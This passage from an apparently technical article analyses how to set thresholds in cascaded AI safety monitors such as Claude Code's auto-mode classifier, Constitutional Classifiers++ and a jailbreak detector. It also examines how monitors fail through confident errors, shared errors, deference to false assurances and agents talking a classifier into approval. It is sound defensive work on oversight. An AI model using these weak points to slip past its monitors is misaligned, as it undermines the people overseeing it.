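By the gated-chain formula, stage 1 should act as if the odds of harm were about 19 times (0.889/0.047) their actual value, which here means as if one action in 54 were harmful. Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false blocks, and a change to stage 1's instruction would raise its detection rate by one percentage point. For stage 1 alone, the change would be worthwhile only if it raised the false-positive rate by less than 0.1 points. With stage 2 behind it, the limit is about 1.9 points, because stage 2 removes most of the extra false flags.

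Stage 2 prevents about 80,900 false blocks per million actions but adds 104 misses. Ignoring running costs, using both stages is best when a miss is between about 5 and 780 times as bad as a false block. Above that range, stage 1 should block actions by itself, and below it, neither stage is worth using. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, both limits would be about ten times higher.

A false block usually causes a single retry, and 780 retries may be acceptable if they prevent a deleted database. Frequent false blocks also interrupt the user, because Claude Code goes back to asking the user after twenty blocks in a session. At stage 1's false-positive rate, a session would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 for the full chain. Blocking on stage 1 alone would therefore bring back many of the prompts that auto mode is meant to replace.

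These figures are imprecise because they come from only 52 harmful actions. The 17% miss rate corresponds to nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% for stage 1 falls between three misses (5.8%) and four (7.7%), and Anthropic doesn't explain why. Stage 2 therefore added five or six misses, so the limit of 780 could be from about 350 to 1,900. The factor of 19 is more reliable because it depends mainly on the false-positive rates, which come from 10,000 actions. It would still be about 16 if stage 2 upheld only 75% of correct flags.

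The 52 actions also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may miss more often. The limit depends on the kind of harm too. On the synthetic leaks, stage 2 added misses in only 3.9% of cases, which would raise the limit from 780 to about 2,100.

### Are the two settings consistent with each other?

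If both stages had Gaussian scores and independent errors, the published error rates would be enough to calculate how bad a miss must be, relative to a false block, for each stage's setting to be best. At a harm rate of one in 1,000, stage 1's setting would be best if a miss were as bad as about 64 false blocks, and stage 2's if it were as bad as about 47. We would expect similar figures from two stages tuned for the same chain. If stage 1 worked alone, its setting would be best only if a miss were as bad as about 1,200 false blocks. If a miss were that bad, it would be better to remove stage 2.

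This is weak evidence, because stage 1's figure could be anywhere from about 30 to 180, depending on its true miss rate. The two stages are also unlikely to err independently. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had said "Clean up the PR" but had not mentioned overwriting the shared history. Stage 2 has no more evidence than stage 1 about what the user agreed to.

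Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, and removes the tool output so that hostile text in a file can't influence the classifier. Including both made the classifier worse on the overstepping actions, so giving the second stage more material would not necessarily help.

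Claude Code also applies a set of rules before stage 1. They allow read-only tools, edits within the project folder and command types the user has approved in advance. The classifier never checks actions they allow, so the rules should allow only very safe ones. When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad permissions, such as running any shell command, because the classifier would otherwise never see the most dangerous commands.

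### Constitutional Classifiers++

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a cascade that screens Claude conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from internal testing. The first stage sends about 10% of traffic to the second, which makes the final decision.

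The first-stage model costs about a third as much to run as the second, but it reads everything, so it accounts for about 77% of the total cost. Halving the share of traffic it sends on would save only about 11%, which left little reason to raise its threshold. The whole system costs 5.4 times less than an earlier single classifier. A cheaper second-stage model accounts for a factor of three, and the cascade and other changes account for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

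The later production version replaces the first model with a probe, a very small classifier that costs almost nothing to run because it reads internal activations Claude already produces. The probe sends on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system costs about an eighth as much as the earlier cascade. Almost all of the remaining cost comes from the second stage, so the first stage's threshold now matters more for the total cost. Halving the share of traffic sent on would nearly halve it.

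In a month-long trial on real traffic, the production version flagged 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of those the probe sent on. If nearly all the traffic was harmless and the second stage catches most of the harm it sees, the gated-chain formula implies that the probe should act as if the odds of harm were roughly 100 times higher than they are. The team was right to set a low threshold, but the paper doesn't give enough information to tell whether it is low enough.

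Cunningham and colleagues set the second-stage threshold in the earlier cascade as if that stage worked alone, so that it would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The second stage of a gated chain can usually have a lower threshold than it would alone, but lowering it here may have gained little. The cascade flagged 0.036% of real traffic, and the earlier single classifier, calibrated to the same 0.1%, flagged 0.038%. The comparison is rough because the two systems use different models, but it suggests that a first stage with a threshold this low seldom clears a case that the second would have flagged.

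In the production version, the probe also passes on its score, not just its verdict. For conversations that reach the second stage, the final score is a weighted average of the two stages' log-odds scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. This is close to summing the log likelihood ratios, which is best when errors are independent. The larger classifier gained much more from the probe than from a smaller classifier of its own kind, and its scores were less correlated with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. A weak monitor that works differently can therefore help more than another version of the same monitor.

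### Sending on only the uncertain cases

In an uncertain-band cascade, the first monitor passes low scores and flags high ones for good, and sends only the middle band to the second monitor. The band's lower edge follows the rule for final passes, and its upper edge the rule for final flags. With F2, D2 and M2 as before, and free review, the first monitor should send a case on when its likelihood ratio is between

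T · F2 / D2 and T · (1 − F2) / M2

where T is the threshold for a single monitor. If the second monitor makes each type of error 5% of the time, the band runs from T/19 to 19T. With error rates of 30%, it runs only from 0.43T to 2.3T. When misses and false alarms are equally bad, the rule becomes even simpler: send on any case whose probability of harm is between the second monitor's error rate and 1 minus that rate.

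*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests such a cascade on requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe on Gemini's activations judges every request, and a separate prompted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges the uncertain ones. The team chose both thresholds on validation data to minimise a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic and 5 on misses, which corresponds to T = 10. These weights apply to rates, and harmful requests are rare, so a single miss counts for more than a single false positive. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a miss counts about 1,000 times as much.

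The team can choose the two edges separately. It starts with a cascade that sends everything to Flash, then returns cases to the probe from both ends of the score range. At each step, it takes cases from whichever end adds less error per call saved. The same principle applies in a longer chain, where every stage should get the same return on its last unit of spending. If the budget falls between two settings, the system could choose between them at random, but the setting with the lowest error never requires this. Random choices would also let a malicious user repeat a request until it got through.

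On the test data, the weighted error was 2.6% for the probe alone and 2.0% for Flash alone. The best cascade had a lower error than either, and a cascade could beat Flash alone at about one fiftieth of its cost. Sending more requests to Flash than the best cascade did made the results worse, which suggests that the probe's verdicts were better than Flash's at the extremes of the probe's range. The paper gives the share of requests sent on to Flash as 8% in one place and 3% in another. The confidence intervals overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive model, was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of spending.

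The test requests differed from the validation data in several ways, including much longer prompts. This makes the result more relevant to real use, but the chosen thresholds may not be the best for the test data.

### When the second monitor would do better alone

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, describes a small security model with a fast mode that outputs a probability directly and a slow mode that writes out an answer. A gate sends a case to the slow mode when the fast mode's output is uncertain. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases passed) for three tasks. The last row shows plain accuracy.

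| Task | Fast mode | Slow mode | Cascade | Cases sent on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing AI agents' behaviour | 73.7% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 9% |
| Detecting phishing emails | 92.5% | 60.1% | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Reviewing source code | 84.1% | 88.8% | 90.2% | 36% |
| Judging findings from security tests | 83.3% | 95.8% | 87.5% | about half |

When reviewing agents' behaviour, the cascade took 133 milliseconds per case instead of 568, but it was two points less accurate than the slow mode. With only 236 cases, the confidence interval for this difference runs from −8.3 to +4.5 points, so the cascade may have lost no accuracy.

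Whether the cascade or the slow mode is better also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The cascade caught 103 of 125 risky cases, compared with 91 for the slow mode, but it also flagged 35 of 111 safe ones instead of 20. Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, which corresponds to T = 1. The cascade's extra catches outweigh its extra false alarms when T is below about 0.71. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, T is that low only when a miss is at least 1,400 times as bad as a false alarm.

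According to Mayoral-Vilches, a cascade beats both of its parts when they are about equally good and make mistakes on different cases. Code review fits this description. When one part is clearly better, the cascade usually falls between the two. On the security-test findings, it was 8.3 points less accurate than the slow mode, even though it used that mode for about half the cases. The phishing result is barely an exception, because the gate sent on only eight emails in 1,000, which made the cascade almost the same as the fast mode.

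An uncertain band works only if it contains most of the first monitor's errors. In another test, the fast mode had to recognise whether a model had refused a request. It was right on 94.8% of all cases, and on 99.6% of those that remained after the 15% with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 were sent on. Widening the band to scores between 0.1 and 0.9 left the fast mode with 60% of the cases, and it got all of them right.

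### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

Escalating only prompts in a middle band of scores fails if the first monitor is confident and wrong. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* with GuardChain, a three-stage chain that detects jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. A filter looks for fixed patterns, a lightweight classifier scores the words in the prompt, and a small neural network judges prompts that score between 0.35 and 0.65.

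The first test used prompts from the same sources as the chain's training data and measured the F-score, which combines precision with the detection rate and is at most 1. The lightweight classifier alone scored 0.968 and the neural network alone 0.960, but the chain scored 0.911. Only 1.9% of prompts reached the network, and leaving it out made almost no difference. The loss came from adding the pattern filter, which decided about 18% of prompts before they could reach a better monitor. Later monitors couldn't correct its errors, so it should have decided prompts only on very strong evidence.

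They then tested the chain on 3,196 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones from unfamiliar sources. The first two stages missed 2,307 of the harmful prompts, or 72%. Many contained words that the classifier hadn't learned to associate with jailbreaks, so it gave them low scores and passed them with confidence. The network caught 397 of them, which left about 60% of the harmful prompts undetected. Majhi and colleagues write that all 2,307 bypassed the network, but the 397 it caught must have reached it. But only about 670 prompts reached the network, so it didn't process most of the prompts that the chain missed.

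Widening the band from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65 raised the F-score on unfamiliar prompts from 0.478 to 0.573, but made almost no difference on familiar ones. In theory, the wider band suits a second monitor that is wrong 35% of the time. The network was wrong on only about 4% of familiar prompts, so the band should have been much wider still if review took no resources. But the network may make more errors on the uncertain prompts, which would justify widening the band less.

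Sending everything to the network would also produce false alarms. It detected 97.5% of the unfamiliar harmful prompts but, judging by its reported precision, also flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless ones. The test is a poor guide to false alarms because it contains so few harmless prompts. A monitor that flagged everything would have an F-score of 0.985, slightly above the network's 0.981.

No choice of band will help if the first monitor's score no longer tracks the probability of harm. The designer can detect this by sending a random sample of confident passes to the second monitor. If the second monitor flags a much larger share of them than it did in testing, the cases have probably changed.

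### When both monitors are wrong about the same cases

Sending a confident error to a second monitor helps only if that monitor gets the case right. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared how language models and two cheaper models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. The cheaper models output only a probability for each permitted answer. Rao and Callison-Burch then used the recorded verdicts to simulate cascades that send a cheap model's least confident verdicts to a language model.

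The accuracy results were disappointing. When the language models judged one criterion at a time, the best cascade starting with Jev beat the best single judge by 2.0 percentage points, with the threshold chosen on the same data used to measure the gain. When the researchers chose the threshold on one half of the data and tested it on the other, the largest gain was 1.5 points. On six of the nine datasets, the cascade did worse than the best single judge, by up to 7.3 points.

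Jev's gains were small mainly because the language models tended to make the same errors. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. More expensive language models repeated the errors almost as often. Some of these cases may have had doubtful labels, since the human raters often disagreed about them. Adding a language model to the Decider helped little because the Decider was already the best single judge on most datasets.

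The savings varied greatly between datasets. A Jev cascade that matched the best language model cost 6.6% as much on chemistry answers, but 99.8% as much on essays by English learners. On those essays, Jev's confidence had almost no relation to whether it was right, so it wasn't useful for choosing which cases to send on. A team can't assume that a threshold or a saving from one dataset will carry over to another.

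In GuardChain, the second monitor could have corrected many of the first monitor's confident errors, but those cases were never sent to it. In the rubric cascades, the second judge would have repeated most of Jev's confident errors. GuardChain therefore needed to send on more cases, while the rubric cascades needed a different kind of second judge. A designer can tell which problem a chain has by running both monitors on the same labelled cases and counting how often the second is right when the first is confidently wrong.

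### How far these results support the theory

The false-positive and miss rates in Claude Code moved as the gated-chain theory predicts, but they had to move that way. The lenient first stages in Claude Code and Constitutional Classifiers++ are better support for the theory, because their developers could have chosen differently. Both teams wanted to avoid losing harmful cases at the first stage, and both chose the kind of setting the formula gives. The evidence on shared errors is stronger still. The rubric cascades gained little when the judges made the same mistakes, and the larger classifier in Constitutional Classifiers++ gained most when paired with a monitor that worked differently.

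None of these studies tests the optimal priors directly. The developers tuned thresholds and instructions empirically, without setting a working prior. An instruction to err on the side of blocking shifts the threshold, but nobody has measured which prior it corresponds to. The systems are also gated or use an uncertain band, whereas the theory of open-minded first monitors and closed-minded last ones applies to open chains.

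Testing that theory would take far more data than any of these studies has on harmful cases. In the running example, the best wrong priors lower the risk by only 0.0028. A team would need about 70,000 labelled cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small, even if it tested both settings on the same cases.

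## How language models use earlier verdicts, and how to test a chain

The theory of open chains assumes that a later monitor multiplies the odds of harm by the right factor when it sees an earlier verdict, but a language model may not do this. The published error rates of deployed AI chains are little help in checking this, because most of those chains don't show the first verdict to the second stage. But several experiments have given models an earlier verdict and measured what changed.

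### What an earlier verdict does to a reviewer

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were open to attack. Each piece appeared once with an earlier verdict of "safe" and once with "vulnerable". The gap between the two conditions, measured from detection and false-positive rates, averaged 23.5%. Both rates moved by nearly the same amount, and models often switched to "vulnerable" without finding the actual flaw.

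Such a shift can be correct, because a flag from the first monitor should lower the second monitor's threshold, which raises both rates. The experiment can't show whether the models' shift would be right in a real chain, because every piece of code appeared with both verdicts, so the verdicts carried no information. But some models flagged code less often after an earlier verdict of "vulnerable", which would be wrong with any useful first monitor.

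*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on messages from a compliance system with three classes. An earlier classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors without seeing the classifier's label, but only 25 when it saw the label. The study also showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for another 219 messages, which the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without seeing a label.

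GPT-4.1 never saw a correct label in this part of the study, so the results measure the harm from wrong labels but not the benefit of right ones. In the real workflow, it would have seen correct labels for the 219 messages, 52 of which it misjudged without seeing labels. If the correct labels had fixed 23 of those 52 errors, they would have offset the harm from the wrong ones. A designer therefore can't tell from these results whether to hide the labels.

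The effect of earlier numerical scores also varied between tasks. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average rating fell from 5.0 out of 5 to about 4.4 when the prompt included an earlier score, and the drop was nearly the same whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new rating by about 0.27. A monitor that used earlier scores correctly would respond to their size in both tasks.

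### Models may trust passes more than flags

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested eleven model configurations on vulnerable and repaired versions of functions from real programs. The models also received notes formatted as output from a code-analysis program. Some of the notes falsely claimed either that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing.

Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered the detection of vulnerable functions by up to 19 points. The drop was statistically significant for five of the eleven configurations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and they raised it for two configurations because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. Yet when Liu and Gao asked it only to check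 each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could therefore usually recognise a false assurance, but it often didn't check the assurances during the audit.

The notes made claims about particular lines of code, whereas a bare flag or pass gives a model nothing specific to look up. If the pattern carries over to verdicts, the first monitor's wrong passes would change the second monitor's verdict more often than its wrong flags would. By the formula for the working prior q1, the first monitor in an open chain should then flag more readily than the Gaussian example suggests. A gated chain is safer in this respect because its second stage receives only flags, which models seem more inclined to check.

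Warnings in the prompt are an unreliable remedy. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' compliance task, an instruction to disregard earlier scores removed the average loss of accuracy, but when models rated a summary, it didn't reduce the shift in their ratings. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't clearly help in either task. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges that used an incomplete record to check whether documents were current. After a warning that the record might be incomplete, three of the four judges caught most or all of the problems the record had led them to miss, though one of these recoveries could be due to chance. Their false alarms also returned to about the same level as without the record. The judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to ignoring it, when in theory they should have given it partial weight.

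Liu and Gao had more success with a separate call that checked each claim and gave the main reviewer a list of those the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, and did not reduce it when the notes were true. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance.

Verdicts on other cases can also affect a model's decisions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the recorded outcomes and the facts of past cases separately, and found that the two push a new decision in opposite directions. A monitor that judges many cases in one conversation may therefore have a different threshold at the end than at the start.

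### How much weight models give to other people's verdicts

To measure whether a model gives a verdict the right weight, researchers have to tell it how accurate the verdict is. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models this way in scenarios about a medical diagnosis, a legal case and an investment. Each model received one piece of private evidence and the decisions of one to three advisers, all with the same stated accuracy. Both answers were equally likely at the start.

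If a piece of evidence is right with probability a, it should shift the log odds by ln(a / (1 − a)). The study estimated the factor by which the models multiplied this shift, called the weight. A weight of 1 is correct, and a higher weight means the model relied on the evidence too much. The last column shows how accurate the advisers would have to be for the model's weight on them to be correct.

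| Scenario | Stated accuracy | Weight on own evidence | Weight on advisers | Accuracy implied by the weight on advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 58% |
| Medical | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65% |

In the study's interpretation, uncertainty makes models conform. The last column suggests a simpler explanation, that models don't adjust enough to the stated accuracy. The advisers' accuracy ranged from 55% to 70%, but the models responded as if it ranged only from 58% to 65%. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because each level of accuracy appeared in only one scenario. Under either explanation, telling a second monitor the first one's error rates may change its behaviour less than it should.

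Whether the advisers were people or AI systems made no measurable difference. When the evidence was evenly balanced, the models followed their own evidence 61% of the time in the investment scenario and 40% in the legal one. If the monitors in the earlier herding example followed their own evidence in only 61% of ties, the chance of a wrong herd would rise from 15.5% to about 23%, provided later monitors read the verdicts correctly.

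In *Steering the Herd*, Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) found the opposite tendency. Their models played buyers who decided in turn whether to buy a new car, each with a private message of known accuracy. Compared with Bayes' theorem, the models reacted too little to messages that agreed with their existing belief and too much to messages that contradicted it. For example, a buyer who is 80% sure the car is good and receives an unfavourable message with 70% accuracy should still be 63% sure and buy, but a buyer who overreacts may not. The models therefore needed a stronger consensus than Bayesian buyers before they ignored their own messages.

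People show a similar pattern with advice from AI. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected 60,252 pairs of people's beliefs before and after they saw an AI recommendation. People didn't know how accurate the recommendations were. Those with extreme beliefs hardly changed them when the recommendation agreed. When it disagreed, they changed their beliefs more, and by more than people with moderate beliefs did. If everyone had assumed the recommendations were 70% accurate, Bayes' theorem would predict a change of 20 points from a belief of 50%, but a drop of only 11 points from a belief of 90% when the recommendation disagreed.

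### Herding among thousands of agents

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when models react to one another over a long series of decisions. The study used 168,480 agents created from 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one.

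For each model, one group of 1,440 agents worked without seeing others' recommendations. In the weak-influence condition, eight groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far, with the songs in random order. In the strong-influence condition, another eight groups saw the songs sorted by that number.

The researchers compared each song's share of recommendations with its share in the independent group, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times as high as people's under weak influence and four times as high under strong influence. Models without built-in reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level under strong influence.

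The human figures come from an earlier experiment called Music Lab, in which people listened to songs and chose which to download. In 15 of its 16 groups with visible counts, later choices matched the independent ranking better than earlier ones did. The models did not consistently correct in this way. Music Lab used different songs and a different task, so its figures are only a rough benchmark.

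Recommending songs also differs from monitoring because taste has no right answer and a poor recommendation had no consequences for the agents. The agents also chose which songs to examine, so a popular song had more chances to gain recommendations, while a monitor has to judge the case it receives. When the researchers let agents examine 12 songs instead of four, the divergence fell. The experiment is therefore more relevant to agents that choose which of many alerts to investigate than to a chain of two or three monitors.

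These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because earlier verdicts may matter most when a model's own evidence is weak. The car buyers held on to an explicit message of known accuracy, whereas the song agents had only titles, lyrics and an assigned taste, and followed the crowd. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, which also fits this explanation, flaws that require reasoning about what the code means were 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible to outside cues as flaws with a recognisable surface pattern. A correct Bayesian monitor would also rely more on others when its own evidence is weak, so this pattern alone is not a bias. None of these experiments varied only the strength of a model's own evidence, so the explanation remains untested.

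There also appears to be no published experiment that gives AI monitors the best wrong priors from the theory and measures the chain's final errors. The conformity experiments test only one of the theory's assumptions, that models read verdicts correctly.

### When two monitors make the same mistakes

Even a monitor that weighs each verdict correctly will misjudge the probability of harm if it treats shared errors as independent. Suppose 1% of cases are harmful, and two monitors each flag 5% of harmless cases and 80% of harmful ones. One flag multiplies the odds of harm by 0.80/0.05, or 16, which raises the probability from 1% to 14%. If the errors were independent, a second flag would multiply the odds by 16 again and raise the probability to 72%.

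Now suppose the two verdicts have a correlation of ρ = 0.6 among harmless cases and the same correlation among harmful ones. If a monitor flags a share r of the cases in one of these groups, then once the first monitor has flagged a case, the second flags it with probability

r + ρ · (1 − r)

When the first monitor has flagged a case, the second also flags it 62% of the time if the case is harmless and 92% of the time if it is harmful. The second flag therefore multiplies the odds of harm by only 0.92/0.62, or about 1.5, and raises the probability of harm from 14% to 19%. On the log-odds scale, the two flags together count as much as 1.14 independent ones.

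| Verdicts | Probability of harm if errors are independent | Probability of harm with a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Two flags | 72% | 19% |
| One flag and one pass | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Two passes | 0.04% | 0.15% |

The middle row doesn't change. When the first monitor flags, the second passes with probability (1 − ρ)(1 − r). The factor 1 − ρ is the same for harmful and harmless cases, so it cancels in the likelihood ratio. In this example, only agreement between the monitors needs a discount. The cancellation is exact only if the two monitors have the same error rates and the correlation is the same in both groups.

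In a gated chain with these monitors, the correlation raises the false-positive rate from 0.25% to 3.1%. It also lowers the miss rate from 36% to 26%, because the second monitor rejects fewer of the first one's correct flags. Shared errors therefore make the second stage worse at removing false alarms, which is its main purpose.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a harder set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even if they came from different companies. For yes-or-no verdicts, a designer needs to know how often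 the second monitor errs on the cases that the first gets wrong. The paper's figures can't be used directly for this, because they measure agreement when both models are wrong, and two wrong yes-or-no verdicts are always the same.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured shared errors in rough numerical estimates. If the errors of N estimates have an average correlation of ρ, the estimates are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates from different models were worth 1.65 independent ones. Thirty estimates from a single model were typically worth about 1.1. These were small models, and the panels of nine and ten model judges described earlier were worth somewhat more, at 2.2 and 3.5 independent votes.

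Using a different model for the second stage helps only if that model is good enough. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the most capable reviewers from another model had an F-score of about 32%, compared with 24–27% for lightweight ones and 27.1% for the baseline, so a lightweight second model brought no improvement. Different models also add their own errors. A keyword search attributed 9.4% of the reviewers' false alarms to gaps or differences in their training, most often when a reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist.

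### Agents that check less when others are involved

The formulas also assume that a monitor's evidence is equally good whether the monitor works alone or in a chain. This may not hold for AI agents that decide how much to investigate. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but doing both was impossible.

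With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. Statistically, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. In a second task, recommending news articles, they explained the gap consistently for only one model.

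Asking the agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. The written requirements alone helped modestly but didn't make agents test more often.

These agents were building software together, not judging cases in turn, but a monitor might also examine a case less carefully when other monitors check it too. In the earlier gated example, where 1% of cases are harmful and a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, two monitors with noise of σ = 0.5 have a loss of 0.083 per case at their best thresholds, compared with 0.120 for one monitor alone. If the second monitor's noise rose to 0.75 because it relied on the first, and the thresholds stayed the same, the loss would rise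 to 0.114, removing most of the benefit of the second monitor.

### A test procedure

A designer can measure deference, shared errors and loss of effort in one test on labelled cases.

1. Collect harmful and harmless cases, from real use where possible. Split them into two halves, one for choosing settings and one for the final measurement.
2. Run stage 1 on every case and record both its score and its verdict.
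3. Run stage 2 on every case three times, in a fresh conversation each time: once with the verdict hidden, once with the true verdict from stage 1, and once with that verdict reversed.
4. Calculate stage 2's false-positive and miss rates separately for the cases that stage 1 flagged and those it passed.
5. Repeat with several thresholds for stage 1.
6. Repeat with several base rates stated in the prompts.
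7. Choose the setting with the lowest cost on the first half of the cases, then measure it once on the second half.

The splits in steps 3 and 4 allow these comparisons:

| Comparison | What a difference indicates |
|---|---|
| Verdict hidden: harmless cases that stage 1 flagged and harmless cases that it passed | Shared false alarms |
| Verdict hidden: harmful cases that stage 1 passed and harmful cases that it flagged | Shared misses |
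| The same cases with a flag shown and with a pass shown | How strongly the verdict influences stage 2 |
| Wrong verdict shown and verdict hidden, separately for wrong flags and wrong passes | Whether stage 2 trusts passes more than flags |
| True verdict shown and verdict hidden | Whether stage 2 does better with the verdict |

If stage 2 gives a probability of harm, the designer can also calculate how much weight stage 2 puts on the earlier verdict. With the error rates from the correlation example, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 16 and a pass divides them by 4.75. If the two stages' errors are independent, stage 2's log odds should therefore be ln(16 × 4.75), or about 4.3, higher after a flag than after a pass. Suppose stage 2 gives a case a 10% probability of harm after a pass and 60% after a flag. Its log odds differ by only 2.6, so it gives the verdict about 60% of the correct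 weight. If the errors are related, the correct difference is smaller than 4.3.

The test set usually contains far more harm than real traffic. The designer should therefore compare settings by T · F + M, calculating T from the base rate in real traffic and measuring F and M for the whole chain. The comparison should include a version in which stage 2 judges without seeing stage 1's verdict and a program combines the two outputs.

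When stage 1 starts to flag more cases, the designer should give stage 2 the new error rates, and stage 2 should respond less strongly to a flag. If its response stays the same, stage 2 isn't using the error rates, and the designer has to tune stage 2's threshold separately for each setting of stage 1.

The base rate in the prompt needs the same kind of check. Changing it from one in two to one in 20 should lower the log odds of harm by ln 19, or 2.9, but a model's estimate may shift much less. It is therefore best to treat the number in the prompt as an adjustable setting and choose the value with the lowest measured loss, even if it isn't the true rate. Varying the rate in stage 1's prompt also directly tests whether the first monitor should act on a wrong prior. In an open chain the expected gain is usually too small to detect, but in the gated example, tuning the first monitor for the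 chain lowered the loss by 19%.

Testing many settings makes it easy to pick one that did well only by chance. Liu and Gao found a prompt that raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the functions used to select it. On new functions the gain was 8 points, which chance could explain.

### How many cases the test needs

The number of harmful cases usually limits the precision of the test. If a monitor misses none of 60 harmful cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 harmful cases without a miss. If the miss rate is around 10%, estimating it to within three percentage points takes about 380 harmful cases.

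Testing stage 2 on the same cases with and without the earlier verdict takes fewer cases than testing it on separate sets. Suppose a wrong pass from the earlier stage makes stage 2 miss 15% of all harmful cases that it would otherwise have caught, and catch 5% that it would otherwise have missed. About 155 harmful cases then give an 80% chance of detecting the net 10-point drop in the catch rate.

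Harmful cases that stage 1 passes are the hardest to collect. If stage 1 misses 7% of harm, a set of 300 harmful cases includes only about 21 that it passed. Reversing the verdicts on the other 279 provides more harmful cases with a pass shown, but stage 1 caught all of these, so they may also be easier for stage 2 to catch. The designer should look for more cases that stage 1 misses, and weight their results by how common such cases are before combining them with the rest.

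Random checks of real traffic will rarely find harmful cases that stage 1 missed. If one case in 10,000 is harmful and stage 1 misses 7% of these, a random sample of 10,000 passed cases contains 0.07 harmful ones on average. It is more efficient to sample heavily from passes with scores just below the threshold and lightly from the rest, then weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. Cases with low scores still need some checks, because a monitor can give a harmful case a very low score.

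Harmless cases are much easier to collect, but measuring a low false-positive rate requires many of them. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 0.03 percentage points takes about 43,000 harmless cases.

### When to measure again and set new thresholds

A new model version or prompt at either stage is enough reason to repeat the test. Between such changes, the designer can extend the earlier check on a fixed set of cases to both stages and track the share of stage 1's flags that stage 2 overturns. If that share changes in real use but not on the fixed set, the traffic has probably changed.

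Disagreements between monitors can reveal some problems without any labels. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows how to calculate which levels of accuracy are logically possible, given how often judges agree and disagree. In the simplest version, two monitors give yes-or-no verdicts, so one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on 14% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 14%, so they can't both be wrong on only 5%. This test can't detect errors that both monitors make on the same case.

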